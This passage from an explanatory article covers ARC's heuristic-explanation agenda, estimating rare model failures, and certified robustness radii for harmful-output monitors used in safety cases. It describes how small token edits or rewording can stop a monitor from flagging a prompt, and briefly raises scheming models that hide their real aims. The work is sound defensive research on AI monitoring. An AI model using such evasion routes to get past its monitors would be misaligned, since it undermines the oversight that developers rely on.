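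A heuristic explanation treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives the estimate that a tenth of them are zeros, though nobody has proved this. The conclusion can change if someone finds more structure. For a small transformer trained to find the largest of several numbers, a heuristic explanation gave accuracy estimates much closer to the truth than the lower bounds from proofs.

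The Alignment Research Center measures the quality of an explanation by how much surprise remains, in bits. It gives the example of a logic circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, the outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, lowers the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the opposite of the other explains the result completely, and the total falls to the 23 bits needed to describe the pattern. The explanation in this example is also a proof, but the measure also applies to explanations that aren't proofs.

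This approach could help estimate very rare failures. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so observing even one case would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million samples. A developer could similarly ask how likely the model is to write a harmful reply without setting off the monitor's alarm.

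*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents such estimators for simple networks without attention. Like bound propagation, the method goes through the network layer by layer, but it tracks an approximate distribution of the activations instead of worst-case limits, using their means, covariances and sometimes higher-order statistics. For networks with four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, it was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

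But those networks had random weights and inputs. Training creates the kind of structure that the method would have to discover. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying and using such structure. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a related doubt that an explanation of a model's performance during training might leave out scheming, in which the model hides its real aims, because scheming may not affect that performance. An ARC researcher replied that, as of 2026, the group has much clearer answers to most of these questions.

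ARC's executive director estimates in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the group has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. The director is confident that neural networks have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them will be feasible.

Even a perfect estimate of the probability of failure differs from a certificate, because a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on ordinary traffic doesn't protect against someone who searches for the failure. ARC proposes searching for a distribution of inputs that makes failures as likely as possible, then training the model on it. This could make successful attacks much harder to find, but it wouldn't prove that none exist.

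### What certificates do well

Certificates rule out classes of attacks, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. If an alarm is certified to go off after any two substitutions, no search algorithm or amount of computing power can find two that prevent it. Results from attack tests can become outdated as soon as someone finds a better attack.

Certified radii are easier to compare than attack results. A monitor may appear robust to attacks only because its testers were less skilled or gave up sooner. If two monitors have certificates for the same prompts, perturbation set and false alarm rate, the difference between their radii doesn't depend on the testers' skill or effort. It may still reflect different proof methods, so the comparison is fairest when both certificates use the same method.

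Certification can also expose a weak monitor. Testing the monitor on every one-token replacement in a flagged input either proves a radius of one token or finds a replacement that stops the monitor from flagging the input, which the developer can then study.

These benefits matter most against attacks that make small changes to known prompts, as many automated attacks do. They matter less when people can easily reword a request, as someone trying to get past a misuse monitor usually can.

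### Use in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A certificate can support one claim in it, that small edits don't silence the alarm. The argument needs other evidence for the rest:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The monitor detects the expected kinds of harm | Recall on new prompts from several sources |
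| Small edits don't silence the alarm | Certificates for a stated perturbation set |
| Harmless users can work normally | False alarm rate with the same settings |
| Reworded, translated and multi-message requests raise an alarm | Tests by skilled attackers |
| The monitor detects harmful aims that the model represents as good | Tests on models trained to have such aims |

The developer can use certificates for individual prompts to make a statistical claim about new ones. Suppose the monitor flags 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen harmful prompts, and 600 of those alarms have a certified radius of at least two tokens. The certified recall is then 60%, with a 95% lower confidence limit of about 57%. If the certificates are correct, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at least about 57% of harmful prompts from the same source would still be flagged after any substitution of up to two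 tokens.

The 57% figure is more informative than an average radius because it counts missed prompts as failures. But it applies to future prompts only if they resemble the sample. An attacker can choose a request from the other 43%, so the safety case shouldn't present 57% as the chance of stopping a determined attacker.

The certificate must also apply to the decision that prevents the harm. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, a certified probe ensures only that an edited prompt reaches the second model. That model may still let the prompt through, so a claim that the system blocks it needs evidence about both stages.
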